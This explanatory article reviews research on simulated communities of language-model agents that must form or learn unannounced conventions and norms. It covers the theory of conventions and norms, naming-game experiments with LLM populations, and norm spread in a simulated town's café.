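# Simulated communities in which language-model agents must discover unannounced conventions

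## What an unannounced convention is and how one could learn it

A simulated community is a computer program in which several artificial agents act, observe one another and react to what they observe. Researchers have recently built such communities with agents based on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from a vast body of human writing. Some communities start with no conventions, and the researchers watch whether the members develop shared ones. Others already have a convention, and the researchers add an agent that does not know it. In both cases the convention is unannounced, meaning that the agent's instructions do not describe it and the agent has to infer it from what the others do and how they react.

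People learn much of their manners this way. The practical reason to test machines on it is that nobody can write every expectation of a workplace or an online forum into an agent's instructions, because there are too many and they change.

### Conventions

The philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) began the modern discussion, started from coordination problems, in which people want to match one another and care little about which option they match on. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) sets out the smallest version, in which two players each choose A or B and do well only if they choose alike. If both choose A, or both choose B, neither would want to switch alone, so these two outcomes are the game's pure-strategy Nash equilibria. A convention is a group's settled pattern of playing one of them. Lewis's full definition has further requirements, including common knowledge,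 meaning that everyone knows the pattern, knows that the others know it, and so on. Later writers kept the central idea that the solution is arbitrary, since the other one would have worked as well.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, ask for less than Lewis did. For them a convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. People say "hello" when they pick up the phone because that is what people say. The theory suits language-model agents unusually well, because it models a human being as something like a language model, which decides what to do by continuing the patterns in its memory. That allows an exact test. Let o be the situation (the phone rings), a the usual act ("hello"), m the agent's memory, and m′ the same memory with a different act a′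 written in wherever anyone, the agent included, said "hello". In slightly simplified notation, the agent is sensitive to convention if

p(a | o, m′) < p(a | o, m) and p(a | o, m′) < p(a′ | o, m′).

Rewriting the precedents in an agent's memory to "duck duck duck" makes the agent less likely to say "hello" than before, and more likely to say "duck duck duck" than "hello". The share of memories that must be rewritten before the agent favors the new greeting measures how strongly precedent influences it.

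The centimetre is a harder case because it can spread without imitation. People use it because it is on their rulers and because the measurements they want to compare with are already in centimetres. It is still a convention by this definition, since another unit would do and precedent alone keeps this one in use. A fishing technique that spreads because it catches more fish is not a convention, however many people copy it.

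### Norms and sanctions

Once everyone says "hello", nobody gains by saying something else. But many of the rules a group depends on are ones that somebody would gain by breaking. In a social dilemma, each member gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does. The standard example is a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, which is open to all and renews itself unless people take too much. Each crew gains by casting one more net, but if every crew does so, the fish run out.

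In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that social norms address this kind of problem, where interests conflict but everyone could still benefit. On her account, a norm consists of expectations. Members know the rule and when it applies, and they prefer to follow it on two conditions. Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, describe these as a belief that others will follow the rule and a belief that others think one ought to. Toothbrushing is common but is not a social norm on this account, because people would brush their teeth whatever their neighbours did.

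Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and the political scientist Barry Weingast start from punishment instead. In their theory, which Hadfield and colleagues restate in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, people avoid what predictably gets punished when a group has two things: a shared classification of actions as punishable or not, and members who will punish on that basis even when they are not the injured party. Punishment includes mockery and refusing to deal with someone. A norm in this sense is a group's classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, upheld by its members' reactions to breaches. A sanction is any reaction by which the group penalises a breach, from a fine or a rebuke to silence. Leibo and colleagues, who also count approval as a sanction, add that the pattern of sanctioning is itself a convention, so that people frown at litterers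 because others do. A convention of frowning can hold people back from something they would rather do, which a convention without sanctions cannot.

Bicchieri and Hadfield disagree on whether a norm needs sanctions. Bicchieri thinks that some norms go unenforced. Hadfield and Weingast's version is easier to use in an experiment, because a program can produce and count rebukes, whereas it is not clear how one would count expectations. But it misses some cases. Bicchieri's hardest example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported in 1972 on the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people. The Ik mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and be owed a favour. They hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone they would have to share with. An observer who counted acts of sharing and rebukes for not sharing might have found neither, yet the norm of reciprocity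 explains most of this behaviour.

### What can be hidden from an agent

A newcomer to a café with two exit doors sees the regulars leave by the left one. (The newcomer is the agent under test, which enters a group that already has its norms; the other members, whom the experimenters supply, are the background agents.) The right door may be locked, which is a law of the simulated world that the newcomer can discover by pushing. It may open onto a longer route to the bus stop, which is a fact about payoffs that the newcomer can discover by walking. Or it may open easily and lead somewhere just as good, but the regulars glare at anyone who uses it. Only the last is a convention, since the regulars could just as well have settled on the other door. It is also the only one the newcomer could not discover in an empty café. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* describes norms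 as soft constraints for a related reason: an agent remains free to break them, though it usually does better not to.

Experiments often mix the three. An agent that stops overfishing a simulated lake may have calculated how fast the fish breed without learning any norm. And when the sanction for breaking a norm is lost points, the norm is hard to distinguish from a scoring rule, because an agent can learn to avoid the loss without learning that anyone objects.

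Whether a group's members can create a convention and whether a newcomer can learn an existing one are separate questions, though easily confused. When a group creates a convention, no option is right in advance. Leibo and colleagues describe the process as random symmetry-breaking, in which some option gets slightly ahead by accident and then gathers precedent. The group also has to be very reliable, because if each of eight members does their part 90% of the time, independently of the rest, all eight do so together only 43% of the time. An experimenter has to rule out that the agents would have agreed anyway, since copies of one language model may favour the same option and so reach the same answer without influencing one another.

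A newcomer's task has a right answer that the experimenter knows, so scoring is straightforward. But the newcomer may have known the answer before the task began.

### How a language-model agent is built

A language model by itself takes in text and returns text, and keeps nothing between calls. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop that gives it observations, stores its memory and carries out the actions it writes.

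In the café, one turn of the loop might go as follows. The program assembles a text that starts with the instructions: you are a customer, you want to order and then go home, and you can step in four directions or wait. It then adds the memory, for example the last few turns in full and a summary of everything before them, and the observation of who is standing where and who has just glared at whom. The model writes some reasoning and an action. The program moves the figure, lets the other customers move, and assembles the next text.

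The model's weights, the numbers set by training, ordinarily stay fixed throughout, so whatever the agent learns about the café has to be kept in its memory. If the summary omits yesterday's glare, the agent has no record of it, and a poor result may be due more to the summary than to the model. Some norms may also be hard to record in text. Leibo and colleagues call a norm implicit if a community cannot put it into agreed words, even though its members agree on what counts as a breach. Their example is how close to stand to the person one is talking to.

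### Why the rules have to be arbitrary

Training text already teaches language models many human conventions. An agent that comes to a counter where six people stand in line will probably go to the end of the line. This is very weak evidence that it learned anything from the six people, because its training text often describes queues. Familiar norms are therefore a poor test. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) both use invented, arbitrary norms for their newcomers instead.

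Real communities also care about such things. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules, where one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else, from silly rules, which a group enforces although their content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. The label is deliberately provocative, and the paper stresses that such rules are not silly to the people who live by them.

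One example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke every part over a grill, including the feathers, and use only dark feathers. On nine foraging trips that ethnographers recorded, the men carried 402 arrows and used nine, and they shot most of the game with a shotgun. A machine that learned arrow-making by watching, and kept only the steps that help an arrow fly, would drop much of this. It would then be like the one man in the village who makes very long arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he does not socialise with them. Such mockery would warn the machine that it had broken a convention, which it could not have learned from the feathers themselves.

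Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that silly rules make it easier to see whether a group still enforces anything. In their model, members meet in pairs under a randomly drawn rule, and each finds out whether the other punishes breaches. Only the important rules carry stakes, but every meeting gives information about how many punishers there are, and a member who comes to think there are too few can leave. In simulations with groups of 100, when signaling a willingness to punish barely reduced a punisher's payoff, groups with many silly rules held together better after a false alarm about enforcement. They also broke up faster when enforcement really had decayed and membership was no longer worth having. When signaling reduced a punisher's payoff by 0.02 per meeting, against stakes of 1 in an important meeting, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly and those with the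 fewest survived.

### The poisonous berry experiment

That model assumes that everyone knows the rules and how to enforce them. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied agents that had to learn both compliance and enforcement from scratch. The agents were small neural networks, not language models, and they learned by reinforcement, which is trial and error with points as the reward. Each population had twelve agents, and eight at a time foraged in a two-dimensional world for episodes of 1,000 steps.

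A berry was worth 4 points. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent ate one, its reward for each further berry fell to 1 point. Agents could fire a "punishing beam" at each other, in which case the shooter lost 20 points and the target lost 35. When an agent ate a taboo berry, the other agents saw it change colour, but it could not see the change itself. Any agent that then hit it with the beam gained 15 points instead of losing 20. Köster and colleagues compared a world with no taboo, a world with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and a world with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one.

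Without a taboo, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. They had eaten many other berries by the time it harmed them, so they could not trace the harm back. With the taboo they did learn, because the beam came much sooner than the poison took effect. Surprisingly, from roughly 30% to 60% of the way through training, groups that also had the silly rule, a pointless taboo, earned more in total than groups with only the useful one. They did so even though each successful punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points.

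Köster and colleagues explain this by noting that chasing and hitting an offender is the same skill whatever the offence, while agents must learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. A second taboo leads to more offences early on, which gives agents more practice at punishing, so they punish the eating of the poisonous berry more quickly and reliably. The data fit this explanation imperfectly. Among the 15 populations that had only the useful taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the next fifth (a correlation of −0.79). In the 15 populations that also had the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39, which could be due to chance. An earlier version of the work, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), found that the benefit tended to be larger when the poison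 was harder to trace and when more players shared the world, though the trend was not smooth.

The argument for taking silly rules seriously, that a community full of arbitrary norms may be quite ordinary, also applies to language-model newcomers. The learning results apply much less. The experimenters wrote the taboos and attached points to enforcing them, so the study is no evidence that agents can create a norm. Its agents also trained for about a billion steps, adjusting their weights as they went, whereas a language-model agent in a café has at most a few hundred turns and whatever its memory holds.

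### What a newcomer can infer, and from what

The 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls the ability such an agent would need "normative competence". It means detecting sanctions, working out which behaviour caused them and adjusting one's conduct. Hadfield and colleagues insist that this is more than knowing a list of norms, since the list changes. They also point out that where a group has never put its classification into words, one can still infer it from which acts people choose without being punished and which tempting acts they avoid.

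Watching which door the café's regulars use can provide strong evidence of a norm before anyone is punished for breaking it. Suppose the regulars use the left door half the time without a norm and 90% of the time under a "left door only" norm. A left exit is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as likely if the norm exists as if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, each left exit multiplies the odds that the norm exists by 1.8, so five multiply them by 1.8 to the fifth power, or about 19.

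Now the newcomer leaves by the right door and a regular rebukes it. If rebukes follow 1% of exits when there is no norm and nearly every breach when there is one, the rebuke multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 100. The factor is smaller if the newcomer instead sees a regular rebuked for taking the right door, because a regular's choice of that door is evidence against the norm. That choice multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5, or one fifth, which leaves a net factor of about 20, roughly the same as five uneventful left exits. A newcomer that initially gave the norm a 1% chance would give it 16% after the five left exits and 95% after then being rebuked itself.

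So watching others is informative well before anyone is sanctioned, but how informative depends on what people would have done anyway. If the right door is much nearer, and only 20% would go left without a norm, each left exit multiplies the odds that a norm exists by 4.5, and five exits multiply them by more than 1,800. If the left door is nearer, and 85% would use it regardless, five exits multiply the odds by only 1.3. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) draws on this idea in suggesting that agents could spot norms by looking for collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. The multiplication also assumes that the exits are independent, whereas five friends who leave together are closer to one observation than to five.

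Seeing more left exits cannot show whether the regulars are following a norm or just a habit. The calculation compared a norm with no pattern at all, but the regulars might go left 90% of the time out of habit, without minding what anyone else does. Each left exit would then be exactly as likely as under the norm. A newcomer can tell the two apart only by seeing how the regulars react to a right exit. A newcomer who never sees one may copy a habit that no norm requires, which is known as over-imitation. Copying is an easy precaution when it only means choosing a door, but not when the habit is hard to copy or there are dozens of habits to copy at once.

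Unfortunately, a norm makes right exits rare. Bicchieri observes in *The Rules We Live By* that people seldom see forbidden behaviour, so foreigners learn prohibitions slowly and by accidentally breaking them. At 90% compliance, the chance of seeing at least one breach in five exits is 41%. At 99% it is 5%. The more closely a community follows its norm, the more a newcomer has to rely on its own mistakes. Those who rebuke a newcomer also seldom state the rule. If the newcomer left by the right door while carrying a cup and without saying goodbye, it may not know which of these drew the rebuke.

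## The naming game: groups of models that settle on a shared word

The simplest experiments begin with a group that has no convention. In a naming game, the players try to call the same thing by the same name. No name is better than another, and nobody is in charge.

Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, give the rules of the minimal version. Each player starts with an empty list of words. At every step the program draws two players at random, a speaker and a hearer. The speaker picks a word at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer already has that word, both players delete everything else on their lists. If not, the hearer adds it.

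Suppose four players have to name a face. A invents "Anna" and says it to B, who adds it to its empty list. C invents "Maria" and says it to D, so the group is split two against two. B then says "Anna" to C, who now has both names. When A also says "Anna" to C, C recognises it and drops "Maria". C passes "Anna" on to D, who adds it, and D drops "Maria" when B repeats "Anna". After six conversations, all four players have only "Anna", although none of them knew how many others there were or which name was ahead. If C had been the speaker in the third conversation, "Maria" could have won in the same way.

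In a large group where anyone can meet anyone, the number of turns each player needs before the group agrees on a word grows roughly with the square root of the group's size, so quadrupling the group only about doubles the turns per player.

### The version for language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) have language models play the naming game. A program draws two agents at random from a group, usually of 24, and each picks a letter from a small pool without seeing the other's choice. If the letters match, each agent gains 100 points, and if they differ, each loses 50. Each agent's memory holds both letters and the points from its last five rounds. The program reshuffles the pool every time so that agents can't reach agreement by always picking the first letter listed.

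The instructions give the payoffs and tell each agent to maximise its own points. They misleadingly describe a game of 100 rounds between "Player 1" and "Player 2", although the partner changes from round to round. They do not mention a group or ask the agents to agree as one, and an agent can judge a letter's popularity only from its own last few partners.

Ashery and colleagues report how often Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, chose each letter after each short history when the pool was just Q and M. Suppose four agents meet in two pairs, and in each pair one opens with Q and the other with M. All four lose points. Each agent then usually switches to the letter its partner just used. Those that opened with Q switch to M 95% of the time, and those that opened with M switch to Q more than 99% of the time. If each new pair again has one agent choosing M and the other choosing Q, all four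 lose points again.

But the agents do more than swap letters. On the third turn, those that opened with M choose M 85% of the time, and those that opened with Q choose M 55% of the time. On average, 2.8 of the four now choose M. All four choose M with a probability of 22%, against 0.5% for Q. Matches then strengthen M's lead, because an agent that matched on M in its first round repeats M 99% of the time.

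### Agreement, and a preference nobody started with

All four models that Ashery and colleagues tested settled on a shared letter when groups of 24 agents chose from ten letters. The models were Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, each in its 70-billion-parameter version, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All but Llama 2 had converged by the fifteenth population round, a unit of time that scales with group size. Groups of up to 200 Llama 3 agents also converged, as did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet. The alphabet result is poor evidence of a convention because the groups settled on A, which single agents overwhelmingly pick before they have played.

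The two-letter version avoids this problem because single agents with an empty memory chose Q and M about equally often, so independent copies of the model would have matched only about half the time. Ashery and colleagues ran 40 groups per model. They also took groups that already agreed on one letter and added committed agents, which always give the other letter, to find how many it takes to overturn the agreement.

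| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M, of 40 | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 1 of 48 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 | 10 of 24 (42%) | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 | 16 of 24 (67%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

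Ashery and colleagues call the effect in the second column of results collective bias, meaning a group preference that its members do not show when tested alone. The effect is beyond doubt for the Llama models. The evidence is weaker for Claude, since 40 flips of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 26 to 14 about 8% of the time.

The preference comes from how the model reacts to its memory. When a Llama 3.1 agent has played M and seen Q, then played Q and seen M, it plays M next 85% of the time. When the two letters are swapped throughout that history, it plays Q next only 45% of the time. If the model treated the letters as interchangeable, that figure would also be 85%. A test of first choices cannot detect this difference, because it appears only once the agent has a history.

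*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, used eleven pairs of ordinary words and four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B). Interaction sometimes amplified single agents' existing preferences and sometimes reversed them. For example, a single Llama agent leans towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more lean towards "gay". The share of GPT-4o groups that settled on "African" rather than "White" rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew.

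This complicates Leibo and colleagues' idea that conventions arise by random symmetry-breaking. Early accidents help decide which word wins in a small group of models, but in a large group the model and the pair of words usually determine the winner in advance. The word is still arbitrary, but a second large group of the same model would settle on the same one.

### How many it takes to overturn a word

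The share of committed agents needed ranges from one in 48 to two thirds of the group. Ashery and colleagues note that a similar experiment with people found a threshold of 25%. Claude's 21% is close, but the models vary so widely that the resemblance may well be a coincidence. The thresholds also depend on how long the committed agents have to succeed, which for most models was 30 population rounds.

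A group of Llama 3.1 agents in full agreement on Q abandons it for M even without any committed agents, although the payoffs make Q as good an equilibrium as M. This happens because the model occasionally tries the other letter and then reacts unevenly to the results. Whether a convention holds in such a group therefore depends on the model's tendencies as well as on the incentives.

The share of agents needed to force a change of word depends as much on the pair of words as on the model. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found a pair for which 3% of a population of DeepSeek agents could force the change in one direction, while the reverse change took more than 63%.

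### People playing the same game

Centola and Baronchelli had run the game with people they recruited online. Two players saw the same picture of a face and had 20 seconds to type a name for it. They each earned 50 cents if their names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. Each player then saw the partner's answer and moved on to another partner. Players did not know how large the group was.

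When any two players could meet, every group settled on one name. The groups of 24 reached full agreement between rounds 20 and 22, and a single group of 96 took about as long. When each player had only four fixed neighbours, players soon agreed with their neighbours, but no name spread to more than 45% of the group in the 25 to 30 rounds available. About 95% of the players' choices were consistent with the minimal game's rules, given what each player had seen.

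People and models both reach a group-wide word by reacting to their latest partners. The people had a harder task in that they could type anything, and the groups of 24 produced between 30 and 83 different names, although a control in which players chose from ten listed names gave the same result. But they also knew that other players existed, which made their task easier. They had signed up to play with a group and saw icons of other players on the screen, while the models' instructions described one partner. The human study can't be used to check whether people share the models' collective bias, because it had too few groups, each free to invent its own names, to show whether people would keep settling on the same one.

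### Networks, and a shortcut for simulating them

In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (October 2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues returned to the question of who meets whom, with 1,000 to 100,000 simulated agents. Querying a language model for every choice would have cost far too much at that scale, so they reused a shortcut from the group-size study. With two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. For each state, Flint and colleagues had extracted the model's probability of choosing each word. The simulation looks up the probabilities for the agent's current memory and draws a word accordingly, without running the model again.

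Passaro and colleagues compared a fully mixed population with three kinds of network. For three of the four models, agreement took longer when agents had fewer neighbours, in one case twelve times as long. The fourth, Llama, often broke this pattern. The network seldom changed which word won, and 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that reached agreement in every run favoured the same word on every network. Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. Its agents always settled on "she" rather than "he" in fully mixed populations of 100,000, but always on "he" when every agent had exactly four neighbours.

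Sparse networks could also help agents agree. Large, fully mixed populations of Llama agents never agreed on "young" or "old", but they agreed every time when each agent had four fixed neighbours. The agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before each meeting, so it had depended on meeting the same partners repeatedly.

The influence of a committed minority depended heavily on its position in the network. On the network with the most uneven connections, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a word was 3% when they held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they held the least connected positions. Earlier experiments could not have detected this because they used fully mixed populations, which have no such positions.

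The reliability of these numbers depends on the table. Flint and colleagues checked it against live answers from Phi-4 for one pair of words and a memory of three rounds. The two differed at the 5% significance level in 4 of 64 memory states, and chance alone would produce about three. They also compared simulated groups with live ones in three cases and found close agreement. These checks provide decent support for using the table as a low-compute substitute for these particular agents, although none of the checks involved a network.

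The copy works because the agents are simple. They answer before giving any reasons and remember only five rounds. The table doesn't cover an agent that reasons first, keeps notes or infers that its partner may keep changing, and such an agent might behave quite differently on a network. The four models are also several generations behind the current ones.

Live agents on small networks agree less readily. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 games among 16 agents based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent had three neighbours and ten letters to choose from, and many games ended with several letters still in use. Longer memories made this worse. On the less clustered networks, neighbours matched 99.6% of the time by the end with a memory of two rounds, but only 85% with a memory of ten. These results don't contradict the large simulations,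 which never varied the number of words or the length of memory, but those simulations' high rates of agreement may not carry over to agents that remember more.

### Could the models be reciting the literature?

Researchers have published on coordination games for decades, and much of this work is presumably in language models' training data. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that Ashery and colleagues may have observed only agents recognising the game and reproducing the behaviour that the literature describes.

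They also object to a rule in the published code that cuts an agent's list down to the matched word after a success, as in the minimal game. The rule tilts later rounds towards that word, so they call the resulting agreement trivial. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, defend the rule as a standard part of the game. Later experiments provide a better defence by showing that agreement does not depend on the rule, though the rule may speed it up. In the group-size study, an agent's memory drops its oldest round, with no cutting after a success, and nearly all the groups still converge. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, a separate team, used the same kind of memory and also saw some of their groups converge fully.

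Recall is harder to rule out. Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules of the game, ten times each, and asked what the setup reminded them of, what to do after a success and how the game would end. Most models identified the setup as a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Fewer, but still many, predicted that the players would converge on one option.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then asked eight models, five times each, whether they were facing a single player or a whole population. Every answer was a single player. The advice to repeat a success is good only against a single partner. In a group, different pairs would succeed with different words and stick to them, so the group would never agree. The groups did agree, so the agents cannot have been following that advice rigidly. The choice frequencies for Llama 3.1 confirm this. After a match on M followed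 by a miss, the model moves to Q 84% of the time, and after a match on Q followed by a miss, it moves to M 94% of the time.

Their argument that agents reciting a script would not give way to a committed minority is weaker. It holds if the script ends in a particular word or tells agents to defend whatever word has won. But a model could also have learned from textbooks to choose whatever its partners have recently been choosing, and such a model would give way. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that a rule of this kind, known as fictitious play, predicts their agents' choices better than a rule based on which letters had been rewarded. Because fictitious play is in textbooks, the good fit cannot show whether the agents worked the rule out or remembered it.

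Recall of the training data probably explains how the agents played the matching game, but it cannot explain which word they chose, which they had to work out through their interactions. No paper in the training data could have specified M as the word a group would settle on. Ashery and colleagues also got agreement on random six-character strings, between which the model had no initial preference. And if the agents had been acting out a story that ends in consensus, the large Llama populations should not have failed to reach it with "young" and "old".

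### No norm to break

Agents that settle on a shared word have discovered little, because the instructions list the possible words and state that the aim is to match. The agents only have to find out which word the others are using.

The agents don't enforce the shared word either, and none is tempted to depart from it, so the group has a convention but no norm. When two agents' words don't match, the scoring rule takes 50 points from each, even if one of them used the common word. No third agent sees the mismatch, and no agent can rebuke the one that deviated or refuse to play with it.

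A newcomer would also learn the word easily. Based on the frequencies for Llama 3.1, an agent with an empty memory that joined a group settled on M would guess right about half the time. If it guessed wrong, it would see its partner's M and switch to it in the next round 95% of the time. One mistake is usually enough because the partner's move shows the newcomer the right answer, which a disapproving look would not.

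## A simulated town where norms spread by conversation

Players in the naming game don't care which letter wins, but a smoking ban takes hold only if smokers give up something they like. Ren, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies*, tried to make norms that require such a sacrifice spread through a group of language-model agents that disagreed about them. They ran the experiment in the café of an existing simulated town.

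### Smallville

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) introduced Smallville, a small computer-game town with houses, shops and 25 residents. Each resident begins with a one-paragraph biography. The program records what each resident does and sees. When a resident has to act, the program gives the language model the memories that score highest for recency, importance and relevance. Two or three times a day, it also asks the model to draw general conclusions from recent memories, a step known as reflection. The model drafts a plan for each day and breaks it into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, one resident would have eaten lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1 p.m.

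Park and colleagues gave one resident of Smallville the idea of hosting a Valentine's Day party. After two simulated days, 13 of the 25 residents, including the host, knew about it, and five guests came.

Local rules spread less well. Some residents walked into the dormitory's one-person bathroom while someone else was using it, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several people. A few entered shops after closing time. Park and colleagues suggested describing the room as a "one-person bathroom", which would probably work, but the agents would then be told the rule instead of having to discover it.

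The residents were also very agreeable. The host of the party rarely turned down a suggestion, even one for a professional networking event, and she gradually adopted other residents' interests. Park and colleagues suspect that the cause is instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. Agents like these may accept almost any norm that somebody proposes, so it is less impressive when they adopt one.

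### From a campaigner to a smoker

Ren and colleagues put ten agents in the café for two simulated days and gave each agent four extra modules: Creation and Representation, Spreading, Evaluation, and Compliance. The architecture is called CRSEC, after the modules' initials. The modules consist mostly of prompts. At set moments, the program sends the model a question about norms, stores the answer and uses it later.

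Three of the ten agents are "norm entrepreneurs", who campaign for norms. One is Abigail Chen, a community volunteer. In her biography, she opposes indoor smoking and speaks up whenever someone breaks a norm. The program gives the model this biography and prompts it to write five norms for a café. Each norm is a record with five fields: the rule in plain words, its importance from 1 to 100, its type, and two yes-or-no marks for whether it is active and whether it is valid. The type is "descriptive" for what people usually do, such as shaking hands, or "injunctive" for what they ought to do. A norm counts only if it is marked both active and valid.

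The other seven agents start with opinions but no norms. Carlos Gomez, a poet, has smoked for years and enjoys smoking while he talks to people. At 9:00 on the first morning he lights a cigarette in the café. Tamara Taylor, who is pregnant and sensitive to smoke, tells him about the harm smoking does. He apologises and puts out the cigarette, but he smokes again 12 minutes later.

This time Abigail notices. Her Spreading module compares what she sees with her stored norms and finds a conflict. An ordinary agent would then use its biography to decide whether to say anything, but an entrepreneur always starts a conversation, so she tells Carlos that smoking inside the café is strictly prohibited.

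The program now prompts the model, on Carlos's behalf, to identify what the two disagreed about and whether a norm would prevent the same conflict in future. If a norm would help, the model writes it down. The program also runs this step on agents' thoughts about what they have observed, so a norm can spread without a conversation. The new norm stays inactive until the Evaluation module has checked that it matches the conversation, that Carlos doesn't already have it, that its type is right, and that it doesn't contradict any of his existing norms. Carlos's norm passes these checks at 9:17.

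These checks make persuasion rather easy. None of them uses Carlos's biography, so his love of smoking cannot block the norm at this stage. He also has no stored norm in favour of smoking that the ban could contradict, since only entrepreneurs start with norms. Once he has accepted the ban, though, a norm that allowed indoor smoking would fail the last check. The first norm an agent accepts on a topic therefore has a large advantage, and at the start only the entrepreneurs have any to pass on.

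From then on, the Compliance module adds Carlos's norms to the prompts that produce his plans and actions. On the second day he goes outside to smoke. He also reminds Sam Moore, another smoker, of the ban when Sam breaks it.

Abigail told Carlos the norm, so he didn't have to infer it. It was unannounced only in that his instructions left it out. In the café that Li and colleagues built for NormGym, the norm stays hidden, and a newcomer has to learn it from the others' behavior and sanctions.

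### Three norms in five runs

Ren and colleagues ran the same setup five times with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. Each run cost more than $500 and took about a week, which helps explain why there were only five.

The researchers counted a norm as accepted when an agent had an active and valid copy of it, and as followed when the agent's plans and actions agreed with it. Three norms, on smoking, keeping quiet and tipping, took hold in every run. By the end of the second day, all ten agents had accepted and were following the smoking ban and the quiet rule. More than 70% of agents had accepted all three norms within a quarter of a day, but it took nearly three quarters of a day for that many to follow the smoking and quiet norms, and considerably longer for tipping.

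The agents' biographies and the published prompts show how much the setup favoured each norm.

| Norm | Agents for and against at the start | Entrepreneurs for and against | Took hold | Related example in the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoking indoors | 7 and 3 | 3 and 0 | Day 1 | The ban itself, in the prompts for creating norms and choosing actions |
| Be quiet in public | 5 and 5 | 3 and 0 | Day 1 | Using an "indoor voice", in the prompt for spotting duplicates |
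| Tip after meals | 5 and 5 | 2 and 1 | End of day 2 | Tipping after lunch, in the prompt for planning the day |

A fourth norm, "maintain a healthy environment", also spread in all five runs, although it was in nobody's biography and no entrepreneur started with it. This is the best evidence that the group produced something new, but the norm may just be a summary of the first one, the smoking ban. When the importance scores of an agent's norms add up to more than 350, the program merges related norms into a more general one, which could easily turn a smoking ban into a norm about healthy environments.

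The number of social conflicts rose at first, as agents with different tastes met, and then fell almost to zero. The fall adds little to the compliance figures, because in CRSEC a conflict arises when an agent sees behaviour that breaks one of its norms. Conflicts therefore have to become rare once all the agents have the same norms and follow them.

Ren and colleagues also recruited 30 people, each of whom watched a replay of one agent's two days and rated samples of the model's answers from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged 5.63 and suggest that the model handled most individual steps sensibly. Creating norms scored 6.44 and planning in line with them 6.43. Checking norms scored 5.14, and picking them up from observation, the step that matters most for learning an unannounced convention, scored lowest at 5.13. The evaluators noted that agents sometimes repeated a thought instead of extracting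 a norm from it, and that most norms received an importance score between 80 and 100.

### How much of this was emergence?

Calling a norm "emergent" implies that it came from the agents' interaction and that nobody built it in. Interaction clearly contributed, since Carlos's biography inclined him to smoke wherever he liked and he changed only after two conversations.

The order of events can help rule out a cause. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) adds a single behavioural rule to the agents' profiles and compares the result with an otherwise identical simulation. In one of its simulated worlds, such rules sometimes changed how much agents contributed in the first period, before any agent had seen what its partners did, so imitation could not have caused the change. In the Carlos case, the talk came first, so the order of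 events does not rule it out as a cause.

But the setup may well have fixed which norms would win. Tipping won all five runs from an even split, which would happen only about 3% of the time if each run were a coin toss. Ren and colleagues credit the entrepreneurs, two of whom favoured tipping while one opposed it. Another possible cause is the prompt for planning the day, which includes "have a lunch and tip after eating" as a sample entry. Every agent plans from that prompt, including the five who dislike tipping, so it could have raised measured compliance without persuading anyone. All five runs used the same biographies and prompts, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. Reversing one entrepreneur's opinion and changing the sample entry would have done much to separate them.

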